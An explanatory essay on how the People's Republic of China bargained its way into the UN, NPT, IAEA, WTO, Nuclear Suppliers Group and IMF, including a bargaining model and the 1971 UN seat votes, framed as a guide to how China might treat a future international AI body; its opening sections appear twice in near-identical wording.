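# How China Has Bargained Its Way into International Institutions It Did Not Design, and What That Suggests for an AI Body

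## What does joining a body designed by others involve?

The People's Republic of China (PRC), founded in October 1949, had no part in writing the founding rules of most of the large international institutions it now belongs to. It took China's seat in the United Nations in 1971, joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, acceded to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. Each entry involved an accession bargain, in which the newcomer makes demands and concessions and the existing members give something in return. The terms varied widely, and they offer some evidence of how China might respond if the United States and its allies founded an international body for artificial intelligence and then invited China to join. No such body exists as of December 2026, though several have been proposed.

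### The institutions

The United Nations was founded in 1945. It has 193 member states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies*. Five of the 15 Security Council members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a substantive decision.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It has 180 member states (IAEA, 2025).

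The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 190 parties, or 191 counting North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), 23 governments cut their tariffs (taxes on imports) in exchange for cuts by the others. Its parties applied it "provisionally" for nearly half a century, and it worked as an organization although it was never formally one.

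The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded the GATT on 1 January 1995, with the GATT's parties as its original members. It administers a wider set of trade agreements, settles disputes between members and reviews their trade policies.

### The split of 1949

The Republic of China (ROC), governed by the Nationalist Party or Kuomintang, helped to found the UN and the GATT, and Article 23 of the UN Charter names it as a permanent member of the Security Council. The Kuomintang then lost a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on 1 October 1949. According to Chao's *The Question of Chinese Representation in the UN*, which takes an avowedly ROC point of view, the ROC held only Taiwan and the islands of Penghu, Jinmen and Mazu after that date, while the PRC held the mainland. Each claimed to be the central government of all China.

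Zhou Enlai, the PRC's foreign minister, wrote to the UN in November 1949 to deny that the ROC's delegation represented China. The Soviet Union moved to unseat the delegation, but the Security Council rejected the motion by six votes to three on 13 January 1950. The ROC kept China's seat until 1971.

The ROC signed the GATT's Final Act on 30 October 1947, became a party on 21 May 1948, and withdrew with effect from 5 May 1950, according to the WTO's *Article XXXI Withdrawal*. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, a study of Taiwan's place in the trade system, says the ROC wanted to keep the PRC from using the agreement. SUNS (1988), a Geneva news service that covered the GATT, reported that the ROC could no longer meet its commitments once it had fled to Taiwan. Both explanations may be true. Czechoslovakia objected that the notice of withdrawal came from persons with "no legal capacity to act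 on behalf of China", and Beijing likewise never accepted the withdrawal as legal.

So when these pages describe an institution as designed without China, they mean without the PRC.

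## What does joining a body designed by others involve?

The People's Republic of China (PRC), founded in October 1949, had no part in writing the founding rules of most of the large international institutions it now belongs to. It took China's seat in the United Nations in 1971, joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, acceded to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. Each entry involved an accession bargain, in which the newcomer makes demands and concessions and the existing members give something in return. The terms varied widely, and they offer some evidence of how China might respond if the United States and its allies founded an international body for artificial intelligence and then invited it to join. As of December 2026, no such body exists, but several have been proposed.

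### The institutions

The United Nations was founded in 1945. It has 193 member states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies*. Five of the Security Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each of these five can veto a substantive decision.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It has 180 member states (IAEA, 2025).

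The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 190 parties, or 191 if North Korea is counted, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. Its five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

In the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), 23 governments each agreed to cut their tariffs, or taxes on imports, in exchange for cuts by the others. The parties applied the GATT "provisionally" for nearly half a century, and it functioned as an organization although it was not formally one.

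The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded the GATT on 1 January 1995, with the GATT's parties as its original members. It administers a wider set of trade agreements, settles disputes between members and reviews their trade policies.

### The split of 1949

"Designed without China" is shorthand for designed without the People's Republic of China (PRC). The Republic of China (ROC), then governed by the Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, helped found the UN and the GATT, and Article 23 of the UN Charter names it as a permanent member of the Security Council. The Kuomintang then lost a civil war to the Communists. Chao's *The Question of Chinese Representation in the UN*, written from an avowedly ROC point of view, recounts that after 1 October 1949 the ROC held only Taiwan and the islands of Penghu, Jinmen and Mazu, while the PRC held the mainland. Each claimed to be the central government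 of all China.

In November 1949, Zhou Enlai, the PRC's foreign minister, wrote to the UN to deny that the ROC's delegation represented China. The Soviet Union moved to unseat the delegation, but the Security Council rejected the motion by six votes to three on 13 January 1950. The ROC kept China's seat until 1971.

The ROC withdrew from the GATT with effect from 5 May 1950, having signed the agreement's Final Act on 30 October 1947 and become a party on 21 May 1948, according to the WTO's *Article XXXI Withdrawal*. Accounts of the motive differ. According to *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, a study of Taiwan's place in the trade system, the ROC wanted to keep the PRC from using the agreement. SUNS (1988), a Geneva news service that covered the GATT, reported that the ROC could no longer meet its commitments once it had fled to Taiwan. Both may be true. Czechoslovakia objected that the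 notice came from persons with "no legal capacity to act on behalf of China", and Beijing likewise never accepted the withdrawal as legal.

### Four ways in

China has entered institutions by four routes, which differ in who can turn the newcomer away and who can name a price.

| Way in | Example | Who can refuse | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing another government in an existing seat | UN, 1971 | A large enough bloc of voting members | Nobody: the seat's rights and duties carry over |
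| Acceding to an open treaty | NPT, 1992 | Nobody | The original drafters |
| Negotiating individual terms | WTO, 2001 | In practice, any member | Every member that chooses to negotiate |
| Admission to a group by consensus | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Any participant | Any participant, informally |

The UN has separate procedures for a new state and for a new government of an existing member. A new state needs nine of the 15 Security Council votes, with no permanent member voting against, and then two thirds of the General Assembly. When two governments claim the same seat, the Assembly decides whose credentials to accept, which the UN says takes a majority. Chao puts the threshold at half or two thirds, and which one applied mattered in China's case. Having a separate procedure for governments helped Beijing in two ways. The ROC was a permanent member and could have vetoed the PRC's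 admission as a new state. Admission would also have left the ROC in its seat, whereas if the Assembly accepted the PRC's credentials, the ROC could no longer represent China.

UN members could argue over the test for which government should hold China's seat, but the change of government gave them no occasion to write special obligations for the new one. In 1950 Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, held that the seat should go to whichever government actually controlled the population. The United States replied that effective control was not enough and that the government also had to respect human rights.

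China did not need a vote or anyone's permission to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article IX, as given in *Text of the Treaty* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a state that did not sign before the treaty took effect may accede "at any time". The terms it joins on depend on whether it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which is how the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state. China had first done so in 1964, so it joined as a nuclear-weapon state, without the compulsory inspections that other parties accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* dates its accession to 9 March 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. A latecomer cannot renegotiate these terms from outside, because an amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes every nuclear-weapon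 state and every member of the IAEA's board. The same rule gave China a veto over amendments once it joined.

The IAEA doesn't fit neatly into any of the four rows. Under the IAEA Statute, the board recommends a state for membership and the General Conference approves it, after both have judged it "able and willing" to meet the obligations. Those obligations are the same for every member, but each state agrees on inspections separately with the agency. According to the IAEA, China became a member on 1 January 1984, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 18 September 1989.

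The WTO leaves the most room for bargaining. Under Article XII of its founding treaty, the *Marrakesh Agreement*, a newcomer enters "on terms to be agreed", which two thirds of the members must approve. *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf's study of GATT and WTO entry from 1948 to 2014, describes a stricter process in practice. A working party, open to any member, examines the applicant's trade policies and negotiates its commitments. Russia's had as many as 50 members. The full membership then typically decides by consensus, so a single member can hold the applicant up. Early in 2026, for example, Uzbekistan's only unfinished bilateral negotiation was with Taiwan, according to UzA's *Uzbekistan reaches final stage of WTO accession negotiations*.

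Members demand more from some applicants than from others. Pelc argues in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) that exporters in the member countries drive the demands, so the entrants with the most valuable markets have to open them furthest. Davis and Wilf put more weight on foreign policy. South Korea, an American ally, joined the GATT in 1967 after three meetings of its working party and well before it had liberalized its trade. Poland joined the same year while it still had a non-market economy, when the United States hoped to draw it away from the Soviet Union. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996 and waited nine years for the United States to let a working party form.

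Because the routes carry such different obligations, a government may fight over which one applies. In the 1980s Beijing asked to *resume* China's place in the GATT, as it had taken over China's seat in the UN. SUNS (1984) explained that a government that merely resumed its place would owe no negotiated concessions, so China would benefit from more than three decades of other countries' tariff cuts without making any of its own. No GATT member would accept that. The compromise left Beijing's legal claim unresolved but still required China to negotiate its terms. The name of the body that handled the request, GATT's *Working Party on China's Status as a Contracting Party* (1988), reflects this compromise.

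The Nuclear Suppliers Group is looser than any of these. It is an export-control group, an informal club of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods to restrict. The *NSG FAQ* describes 48 participating governments that decide everything by consensus, with no founding treaty or legally binding rules. *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Balachandran, Kazi and Patil, 2016) reproduces the entry procedure. Participants weigh "factors" that include whether the applicant can supply nuclear goods, has export-control laws and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent agreement, and they invite the applicant only if every participant accepts. The United States argued in 2011 that the factors are considerations, not conditions. On that reading, the participants can agree to admit an applicant with doubtful qualifications, although any one government can still block a well-qualified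 one.

Balachandran and colleagues, writing in support of India's application, complain that the group relaxed its procedure for China. Applicants are supposed to commit to the guidelines before they are admitted, but China promised in its letter to follow them "once admitted", and the group accepted this. A state can also follow the guidelines without joining, though it then has no say when the participants change them.

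### A simple bargaining model

Bargaining theory gives a way to compare these cases. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) starts with the sale of a house. The seller will take no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £20,000 gap is the surplus to divide. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000.

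In an accession bargain the concessions are the price. Let V be the value of membership to the entrant, c the cost of the terms, and O its outside option, which is what it can get if no agreement is reached. The entrant joins if

V − c > O.

The members admit it if they gain more from its entry, on those terms, than from its absence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership is worth 100 to the entrant and that its outside option, say a set of bilateral deals, is worth 20. It will accept any terms that require it to concede less than 80. Suppose also that the members would lose 30 in sales and influence if it joined and nothing if it stayed out, and that they gain one unit for each unit it concedes. They will then insist on concessions of more than 30. A bargain is possible anywhere between 30 and 80, and an even split of the surplus puts the concessions at 55.

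If the outside option improves to 50, the entrant will concede at most 50, so the range of possible deals shrinks to between 30 and 50 and the even split falls to 40. If it improves to 75, the entrant will concede at most 25, but the members still need at least 30, so no deal is possible.

The members' outside option matters in the same way. If the members would be 20 worse off without the entrant, perhaps because it would build a rival institution, they will settle for anything above 10. With the entrant's outside option back at 20, the even split drops from 55 to 45.

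This arithmetic assumes that each party gets the value of its fallback and the two then split what is left. In another standard version of the theory, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get from the split anyway. With the original numbers, the whole gain from entry is 70 and an even split gives the entrant 35, so it concedes 65. An outside option of 20 changes nothing, because the entrant could not credibly threaten to take 20 instead of 35. An outside option of 50 is a credible threat and reduces the concessions to 50. The two versions differ on how much a mediocre alternative is worth, but a better alternative never worsens the entrant's terms in either.

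The entry procedure determines how much of this bargaining can happen. If a treaty fixes an entrant's obligations at 60, the entrant with an outside option of 20 joins and the one with 50 stays out, because its better alternative can't get it easier terms. If admission requires consensus, the most demanding member sets the minimum. When 47 governments would settle for 30 but one holds out for 60, the range for the first entrant narrows to between 60 and 80, and no deal is possible for the second.

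Patience, like outside options, can strengthen a negotiator's position. Muthoo shows that the more patient side gets the larger share. But waiting can mean losing trade. Davis and Wilf calculate that if China had been allowed into the GATT in 1989, its trade by 2001 might have been more than twice as large as it was. This is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates from the average effects of membership. A negotiator can also gain by making public commitments that would be hard to break, but talks may deadlock if the other side does the same.

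The harder problem is knowing what to count in V. There is good reason to include political gains and losses on both sides of the bargain, as well as those from whatever the institution regulates, which for the WTO is trade. Davis and Wilf found that states applied sooner and negotiated for less time when they were closer to the existing members in their alliances, UN votes and type of government, while dependence on trade with the members had no significant effect. Their data are observational, and they make no definitive causal claim. Kastner, Pearson and Rector apply similar reasoning to China, and expect it to threaten to withhold support unless it gets concessions when its outside options are good and the other members cannot do without it.

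## How did Beijing take China's UN seat in 1971, and at what price?

In telegrams to the UN starting in November 1949, Zhou Enlai called the PRC's government the sole legal government of the Chinese people and told the UN to expel the Kuomintang's delegates and accept his own, according to *Struggle to restore China's lawful seat in the United Nations*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His demands changed little after the first cable. The United States had enough votes to block them for 22 years. In 1971 it no longer did, and Beijing took the seat without negotiating terms with anyone.

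### The coalition that kept Beijing out

In September 1950 the General Assembly voted down Soviet and Indian resolutions to seat the PRC and referred the question to a seven-country committee. Within weeks Chinese troops were fighting a UN force in Korea. From 1951 the Assembly agreed every year, at American urging, to postpone the matter, so it never voted on which government should hold the seat. But newly independent countries in Asia and Africa were joining the UN, and many sympathized with Beijing. In 1960 the postponement passed by only 42 votes to 34, with 22 abstentions.

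The United States changed its method the next year. Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly decides "important questions" by two thirds of the members present and voting, and a simple majority can add new kinds of question to the list. In December 1961 the Assembly added Chinese representation. The United States, Australia, Colombia, Italy and Japan sponsored the resolution, according to *Chinese Representation in the United Nations*, a State Department collection of American cables and memoranda. If 100 members voted, a majority of 51 could now require Beijing's supporters to win 67 votes.

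By the late 1960s, delegates voted twice each autumn, first on a motion to reaffirm the two-thirds rule and then on the "Albanian resolution", named after its best-known sponsor, to seat the PRC and expel the ROC's representatives. The vote totals up to 1970 come from the American record, and those for 1971 come from the verbatim record of the debate, the UN General Assembly's *Restoration of the lawful rights of the People's Republic of China*.

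| Year | "Important question" motion (for–against–abstaining) | Albanian resolution (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 73–47–5 | 44–58–23 |
| 1969 | 71–48–4 | 48–56–21 |
| 1970 | 66–52–7 | 51–49–25 |
| 1971 | 55–59–15 | 76–35–17 |

In 1970 Beijing's side won a majority for the first time. It was still 16 votes short of two thirds, so Taipei kept the seat, but American diplomats could see that the two-thirds rule was in danger. The US mission to the UN calculated that the vote on the "important question" motion would be tied if seven countries changed sides. Britain recognized Beijing but had voted for the motion. Five days after the 1970 vote, a British official told colleagues in a note that London was reconsidering its support (Morgan 1970, *Parliamentary Question*). Britain voted against the motion in 1971.

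Beijing had also started using bilateral diplomacy to win UN votes. In 1969 it told Canada that any country wanting diplomatic relations must support the PRC's place in the UN and stop backing Taipei's. Canada and Italy both recognized Beijing in the autumn of 1970 and voted for the Albanian resolution that November. But both also voted for the two-thirds rule, so Beijing's conditions for recognition did not yet cover the most important vote.

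### The plan to seat both governments

American officials expected to lose well before they changed their policy. In March 1970 the US mission warned that existing tactics would probably lead to Taipei's replacement in 1971 or 1972. That July Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to avoid eventual defeat and advised Nixon to prepare for it.

The alternative was dual representation, in which both governments would have delegations. It had some support. African members had split 18–18–5 on the Albanian resolution in 1970, but the US mission thought most of them agreed that Beijing should come in and Taipei should not have to leave. Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria had spoken in favor of dual representation but voted for the Albanian resolution, which was the only text that would have seated Beijing.

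Finding a formula that either Chinese government would accept was much harder. Belgium drafted one in August 1970 based on "one China, two governments" but withdrew it within weeks, after concluding that it would attract perhaps 25 to 30 votes. Both Chinese governments objected to such schemes because each claimed to represent the whole country. Taipei's ambassador to the UN, Liu Chieh, also told the Americans in January 1971 that his government would lose its reason for being if the PRC replaced the ROC on the Security Council.

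By the summer, Taipei had conceded that a new strategy was needed, according to a message from Secretary of State William Rogers to friendly governments, reproduced in the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Posts*. Under the plan Rogers announced on 2 August 1971, the United States would support seating the PRC, oppose any move to deprive the ROC of representation, and let the UN's members decide who should have the Security Council seat. The draft resolution that Washington and its partners later submitted recommended giving that seat to Beijing.

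The plan also narrowed the two-thirds rule. The old motion made any change in China's representation an important question, which required a two-thirds majority, while the new one applied only to proposals that would deprive the ROC of representation. A simple majority could therefore have seated Beijing, but removing Taipei would still have required two thirds.

China's Foreign Ministry refused the offer on 20 August. (The ministry's later history misdates the statement to 29 August.) It rejected four positions by name:

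- that there were "two Chinas";
- that there was "one China, one Taiwan";
- that the status of Taiwan remained to be determined;
- that Taiwan could be independent.

The ministry wrote that the PRC would "absolutely have nothing to do with the United Nations" if any of the first three, or anything similar, came about there. It called the PRC's seating and the expulsion of the "Chiang Kai-shek clique" two inseparable aspects of one question, and wanted that expulsion to cover every UN body. It also made the legal argument that replacing one Chinese delegation with another was a simple matter of procedure, since other member states had changed their governments, and sometimes their names, without losing their seats.

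This left Beijing no room to accept a compromise later, which was presumably the intention. Beijing could risk being rigid because it had lived outside the UN for 22 years, and the votes of 1969 and 1970 had each gone better for it than the one before. The refusal also changed the choice for other members, because if Beijing would not sit alongside Taipei, a vote for dual representation was in practice a vote to keep Beijing out. Algeria's delegate made this argument in the October debate, and Senegal's said that the PRC's presence was necessary while the ROC's was merely useful.

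Beijing had some reason to suspect that the plan was meant to exclude it. In his 1970 memorandum, Kissinger wrote that a two-China formula could be used as a tactic, because if Taipei stayed in the UN, Beijing would stay away and the ROC would remain the only Chinese delegation. Liu said in January 1971 that dual representation would at least gain time, since the PRC would refuse to come. But Belgium and many of the African governments seem to have wanted both delegations there, and Kissinger had also seen the formula as a possible route to a more normal relationship with Beijing.

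### What Kissinger's visits changed

While the State Department was asking governments to defend Taipei's seat, the White House was arranging a visit to Beijing. Kissinger flew there secretly in July 1971, and on 15 July Nixon announced that he would go too. Kissinger was back in Beijing during the week of the UN vote.

The State Department's own historians conclude, in the *Preface* to their volume of UN documents, that any chances for dual representation "were gone" once Kissinger had returned and announced Nixon's trip. George Bush, then the American ambassador to the UN, disagreed. He told reporters after the vote that Kissinger's visit had not affected the outcome (Munn, 1971, *Red China gains U.N. position*, United Press International). Bush had obvious reasons to say so, since Nixon's trip was still ahead.

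The voting estimates offer a rough test of the visits' effect. Early in 1971, before the first visit, Bush estimated that a general "important question" resolution, one that did not name the ROC, would get 62 votes for and 50 against, with 15 abstentions (Bush (1971), in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*). The motion the Assembly voted on in October got seven fewer votes in favor and nine more against. The wording was different and several more countries had recognized Beijing in the meantime, so the visits can't explain the whole gap.

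The debate itself provides more direct evidence. Just before the vote on the motion, Tunisia's delegate complained that smaller countries knew "absolutely nothing" about the negotiations between Washington and Beijing. He asked the United States to replace "the Republic of China" in the motion with "the representation of Formosa" (Formosa is an older name for Taiwan), and warned that he would have to abstain without some clarification. He did abstain, although he had supported the Americans on the previous vote. Liu had foreseen the problem in January 1970, when he said that if the United States took one step toward Beijing, other countries would want to take three.

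The historians' verdict seems too strong as an account of the voting. Support for the American position had been falling since 1968, and the motion still lost by only four votes. But with a margin that small, the visits could easily have made the difference in 1971. They probably brought forward a defeat that American diplomats already expected within a year or so.

### The night of 25 October

The Assembly took seven relevant votes that evening. The first total comes from DFAT's *Cablegram to Canberra* (1971), in the Australian foreign ministry's published records, and the others come from the UN's verbatim record.

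| Order | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put off voting until the next day | 53 | 56 | 19 | Failed |
| 2 | Vote on the "important question" motion first | 61 | 53 | 15 | Passed |
| 3 | Require two thirds to deprive the ROC of representation | 55 | 59 | 15 | Failed |
| 4 | First Saudi amendment to the Albanian resolution | 2 | 60 | 66 | Failed |
| 5 | Second Saudi amendment | 2 | 62 | 64 | Failed |
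| 6 | Vote separately on the expulsion clause | 51 | 61 | 16 | Failed |
| 7 | Albanian resolution | 76 | 35 | 17 | Passed |

The Americans needed the second vote because the Assembly normally votes on proposals in the order members submit them, and the Albanian resolution had come first. If delegates had voted on it first, a simple majority might have passed it before anyone could raise the threshold. New Zealand defended the American request, arguing that members should know what majority a resolution needs before they vote on it. Albania replied that the whole question concerned credentials and so needed only a simple majority.

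This reflected a real disagreement about the Charter. Article 18 lists the expulsion of a member among the important questions. Honduras added that under Article 6 the Assembly may expel a member only for persistent violations of the Charter and on the Security Council's recommendation, and it saw no such violations by the ROC. Algeria answered that nobody was expelling a member, because the member was China, Taiwan had never been one, and the government in Taipei had ceased to be China's government on 1 October 1949. The Assembly settled the matter by a vote, but which side was right depends on whether the ROC of 1971 was a state or only a delegation with a disputed claim to speak for one.

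The United States won the second vote, on the order of voting, by eight, but lost the third by four. Belgium, Italy, Morocco, the Netherlands and Tunisia switched from supporting the Americans to abstaining, and Ireland switched from supporting them to opposing them. Ecuador, Kenya, Malaysia, Singapore, and Trinidad and Tobago, which had all abstained on the second vote, voted against the motion on the third. If the five countries that switched to abstaining had stayed with Washington, the motion would have passed by 60 votes to 59. China Books Review's *The inevitable vote* says the Americans had expected eight of the abstainers to support them.

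Bush then tried to save Taipei's place by moving to delete the clause expelling Chiang Kai-shek's representatives, so that the resolution would only seat the PRC. Tanzania's delegate, Salim Ahmed Salim, objected that voting had already begun, and the Assembly's president, Adam Malik of Indonesia, ruled the amendment out of order. Bush next asked for a separate vote on the clause. Senegal had seemed to make the same request, but its delegate explained that he only disliked the insulting language and accepted that one of the two Chinas would have to leave, and he withdrew his request. Tanzania opposed Bush's request, and the Assembly rejected it by 61 votes to 51.

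Even a win there would have achieved little beyond delay. If members had then removed the clause, they would have invited Beijing while leaving Taipei's delegation in place, and Beijing had said in August that it would stay away under those conditions.

The ROC's foreign minister, Chow Shu-kai, announced that his delegation would take no further part and led it out of the hall. The Assembly then passed the Albanian resolution as Resolution 2758. The 76 votes in favor came from all 59 countries that had opposed the "important question" motion, 12 that had abstained on it and five that had supported it (Ghana, Israel, Mexico, Portugal and Rwanda).

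The two-thirds rule might have blocked the resolution if it had survived. With 111 members voting for or against, two thirds was 74, and the resolution got 76. But 17 of those 76 votes came from countries that had not opposed the rule an hour or so earlier, and some of them were adjusting to its defeat. Tunisia, for instance, had prepared three compromise drafts in case the rule survived. When it failed, Tunisia withdrew them and voted for the Albanian text. If three of the 76 had voted no instead, or seven had abstained, the resolution would have fallen short of two thirds.

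The order of the votes also mattered because the dual-representation draft came after the Albanian resolution. Once the resolution had passed, Malik assumed, without objection, that members did not want to vote on the draft. So the Assembly never recorded how many governments would have preferred to seat both delegations, which may well have been the first choice of many.

*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (1971) places no conditions on Beijing. It restores "all its rights" to the PRC, recognizes the PRC government's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations", and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and all related organizations.

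The Albanian resolution, which gave Beijing the seat, does not mention Taiwan. According to the American transcript of their meeting on 21 October, before the vote, Zhou told Kissinger that the resolution could not include a clause on Taiwan's status and that the status would remain undecided if it passed. Zhou evidently thought the seat was worth having anyway. Governments still dispute what the resolution implies about the island.

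### Did Beijing concede anything?

Beijing did not have to make the kind of concessions that later applicants to the World Trade Organization made. No member asked it to change a law, open a facility or accept a special duty, though it did drop some of its own demands.

In September 1965 Chen Yi, then China's foreign minister, had said that before the PRC would consider joining, the UN must cancel its condemnation of China as an aggressor in Korea, condemn the United States instead, revise the Charter, and admit all independent states while expelling "imperialist puppets". American diplomats never took the whole list at face value. In a 1969 telegram published by the State Department, they described Taipei's expulsion as Beijing's minimum condition and attributed its attacks on the UN partly to sour grapes. By 1971 Beijing demanded only that minimum. The UN had not withdrawn the Korean resolution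 or revised the Charter, which still names the Republic of China in Article 23.

This was a small concession, because Beijing could not get the Charter rewritten from outside and the existing Charter gave it a veto. It used that veto in August 1972 to keep out Bangladesh, which had just broken away from China's ally Pakistan.

Money was a more tangible cost. China took over the ROC's 4 percent assessed share of the UN's regular budget, and from 1974 it paid 5.5 percent. In the same period, according to the State Department, the United States successfully campaigned to cut its own share from 30 percent to 25. China's rate was high for such a poor country, since members' shares depend mainly on national income. After Beijing gave the UN its income statistics in 1979, its rate fell to 1.62 percent for 1980–82, and it stayed below 1 percent from 1983 to 2000. Economic growth has since raised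 it to about 20 percent for 2025–27, just below the American share of 22 percent.

Beijing received all the rights of China's seat but did not take on quite all of its liabilities. It refused to pay the ROC's arrears of roughly $17 million, and in 1972 the Assembly moved the debt into a special account.

China's treatment of peacekeeping is the best evidence that it entered the UN on easy terms. Beijing saw UN forces as a cover for great-power interference, understandably, since it had fought one in Korea. When the Security Council created forces for Sinai in 1973, the Golan Heights in 1974 and Lebanon in 1978, China took no part in the votes and then refused to pay for the missions. The Soviet Union and France had already withheld peacekeeping money in the 1960s, and the other members had backed away from enforcing the Charter's penalty, the loss of a vote in the General Assembly. China's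 refusal deprived the UN of some revenue, but by not voting, Beijing let through missions it could have vetoed.

China changed this policy a decade after entry, as it opened its economy and improved its relations with the West. In December 1981 it voted to extend the UN force in Cyprus, and in 1982 it began paying toward the missions in the Golan Heights and Lebanon. It joined the Assembly's committee on peacekeeping in 1988, sent its first military observers to the Middle East in 1990 and sent engineering troops to Cambodia in 1992. For 2025–27 its assessed share of the peacekeeping budget is nearly 24 percent, the second largest after the United States. Members eventually got far more from China than they had asked for in 1971, but only after Beijing changed its mind.

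## What has Beijing required about Taiwan when it joins?

Beijing would not enter the UN in 1971 while the ROC's delegates remained there. It also demanded Taiwan's removal from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which both removed Taiwan in 1980. Yet by January 2002 the PRC belonged to three other international bodies that also had Taiwan as a member. Beijing did not accept Taiwan as a second state in any of these bodies, but its terms ranged from expelling Taiwan to changing the name Taiwan used.

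### The long argument with the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and reviews their economic policies, while the World Bank lends for development. The ROC was a founding member of both. Resolution 2758 expelled its representatives from all organizations related to the UN, but the IMF is legally independent and kept the ROC in China's seat. *Toward Universal Membership*, a chapter of the IMF's own history, shows that Beijing and the IMF disagreed for much of the 1970s about what had to happen first.

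In 1973 China's foreign minister, Ji Pengfei, cabled the Fund demanding that it expel the ROC. The Fund's managers believed that China was already a member and that the only question was which government represented it. That government would immediately take on China's obligations under the Fund's charter, so the managers wanted to know beforehand whether Beijing would accept them. Beijing would not discuss membership until the ROC was out. The Fund later explained that if it removed the ROC and nobody took the seat, China would cease to be a member and would have to reapply.

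Taiwan was one obstacle to joining, and the financial requirements were another. China would have had to disclose its reserves and provide gold, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2022), and Beijing wanted the ROC out without taking on any financial obligations itself. In June 1974 the finance and foreign ministries recommended against joining, and China's leaders agreed.

The question came up again in 1976, when the Fund was about to return a sixth of its gold to members in proportion to their quotas, the subscriptions that also largely determine their votes and how much they can borrow. China's portion was 470,708 ounces, worth nearly $60 million on the open market. Beijing's central bank claimed China's "assets, rights, and interests" in the Fund but did not mention obligations, apparently on purpose. The Fund's board withheld the gold and asked Beijing about its intentions. At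 a meeting between the two sides in New York in March 1977, the Chinese diplomat Zhou Nan cited Resolution 2758 and again asked for Taiwan's expulsion first. Formal talks then lapsed for almost three years.

By 1980 the United States had recognized Beijing, and Deng Xiaoping's government wanted foreign capital and advice. A memorandum in the Wilson Center's *Further Chinese Statements on Taiwan's Membership in the INF* (1980) shows that American analysts still thought in late March that Beijing was "unlikely to withdraw" its demand for Taiwan's expulsion. Beijing kept the demand but no longer insisted that expulsion come first. It discussed the duties of membership with an IMF mission and signed a protocol on 4 April, while the ROC still held the seat.

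### Who got the gold

The remaining dispute was about money. The gold due to China now had a net value of about $224 million. China also owed the Fund about $137 million, because the ROC had withdrawn its reserve assets a few days before the UN vote in 1971. The Fund's staff and Beijing agreed that the PRC would receive the gold and take over the debt. Repaying the debt would give the PRC an equal claim on the Fund, so it would end up with the whole $224 million.

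On Friday, 11 April, the United States proposed the reverse. The ROC would get the gold and repay the $137 million, which would be credited to China's account and so go to the PRC. This left the ROC with about $87 million, or nearly 40 percent of the total. Beijing protested on Sunday, but the board adopted the American plan on Monday. Directors with 42 percent of the votes supported it, and others with 31 percent wanted to postpone. On Thursday the board recognized the PRC as China's government, and no director voted against. Beijing made one more informal protest and then dropped the matter. It had given up $87 million that it thought was settled, along with a point of principle, to have the seat to itself.

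The World Bank's board followed on 15 May. The American government had some reservations about the timing. Aaron (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, warned President Carter that a sudden Chinese entry could lose votes in Congress for $8.7 billion in IMF and World Bank funding. But Aaron thought pressing Beijing to wait would damage relations too much, and recommended supporting whatever date it chose. According to Pachetti's *A merger of equals*, a study based on the Bank's archives, the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, resisted the US Treasury's wish for a delay of at least a year.

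Taiwan also owed the World Bank money, which Bottelier and Zhang (2024), in *Why and How the People's Republic of China Entered the World Bank*, call a potentially serious obstacle. The Bank had been thinking about the debt for years. A draft settlement from February 1974, in the World Bank's *China* archive folder, would have cancelled the ROC's shares but left it liable for loans to projects in Taiwan. The Bank would have kept paying out those loans and withheld what it owed the ROC until the ROC had repaid them. The draft never took effect, but it shows that a lender could plan to end a government's membership and still hold it to its debts.

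### What Beijing gained and owed

When China entered the IMF, its quota was 550 million special drawing rights (SDR), the Fund's unit of account, then worth about $1.30 each. The quota had not changed since 1944, and the ROC had declined increases, which would have been hard to justify when it no longer governed the mainland. The Fund raised the quota to SDR 1.2 billion in August 1980 and to SDR 1.8 billion in December, which made it the eighth largest. Its governors also added a 22nd seat to the executive board so that China could have its own director without displacing another developing country. The ROC had not had a director since 1972. In October, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (3)* (1980) put China's share of the vote at 3 percent, against nearly 20 for the United States.

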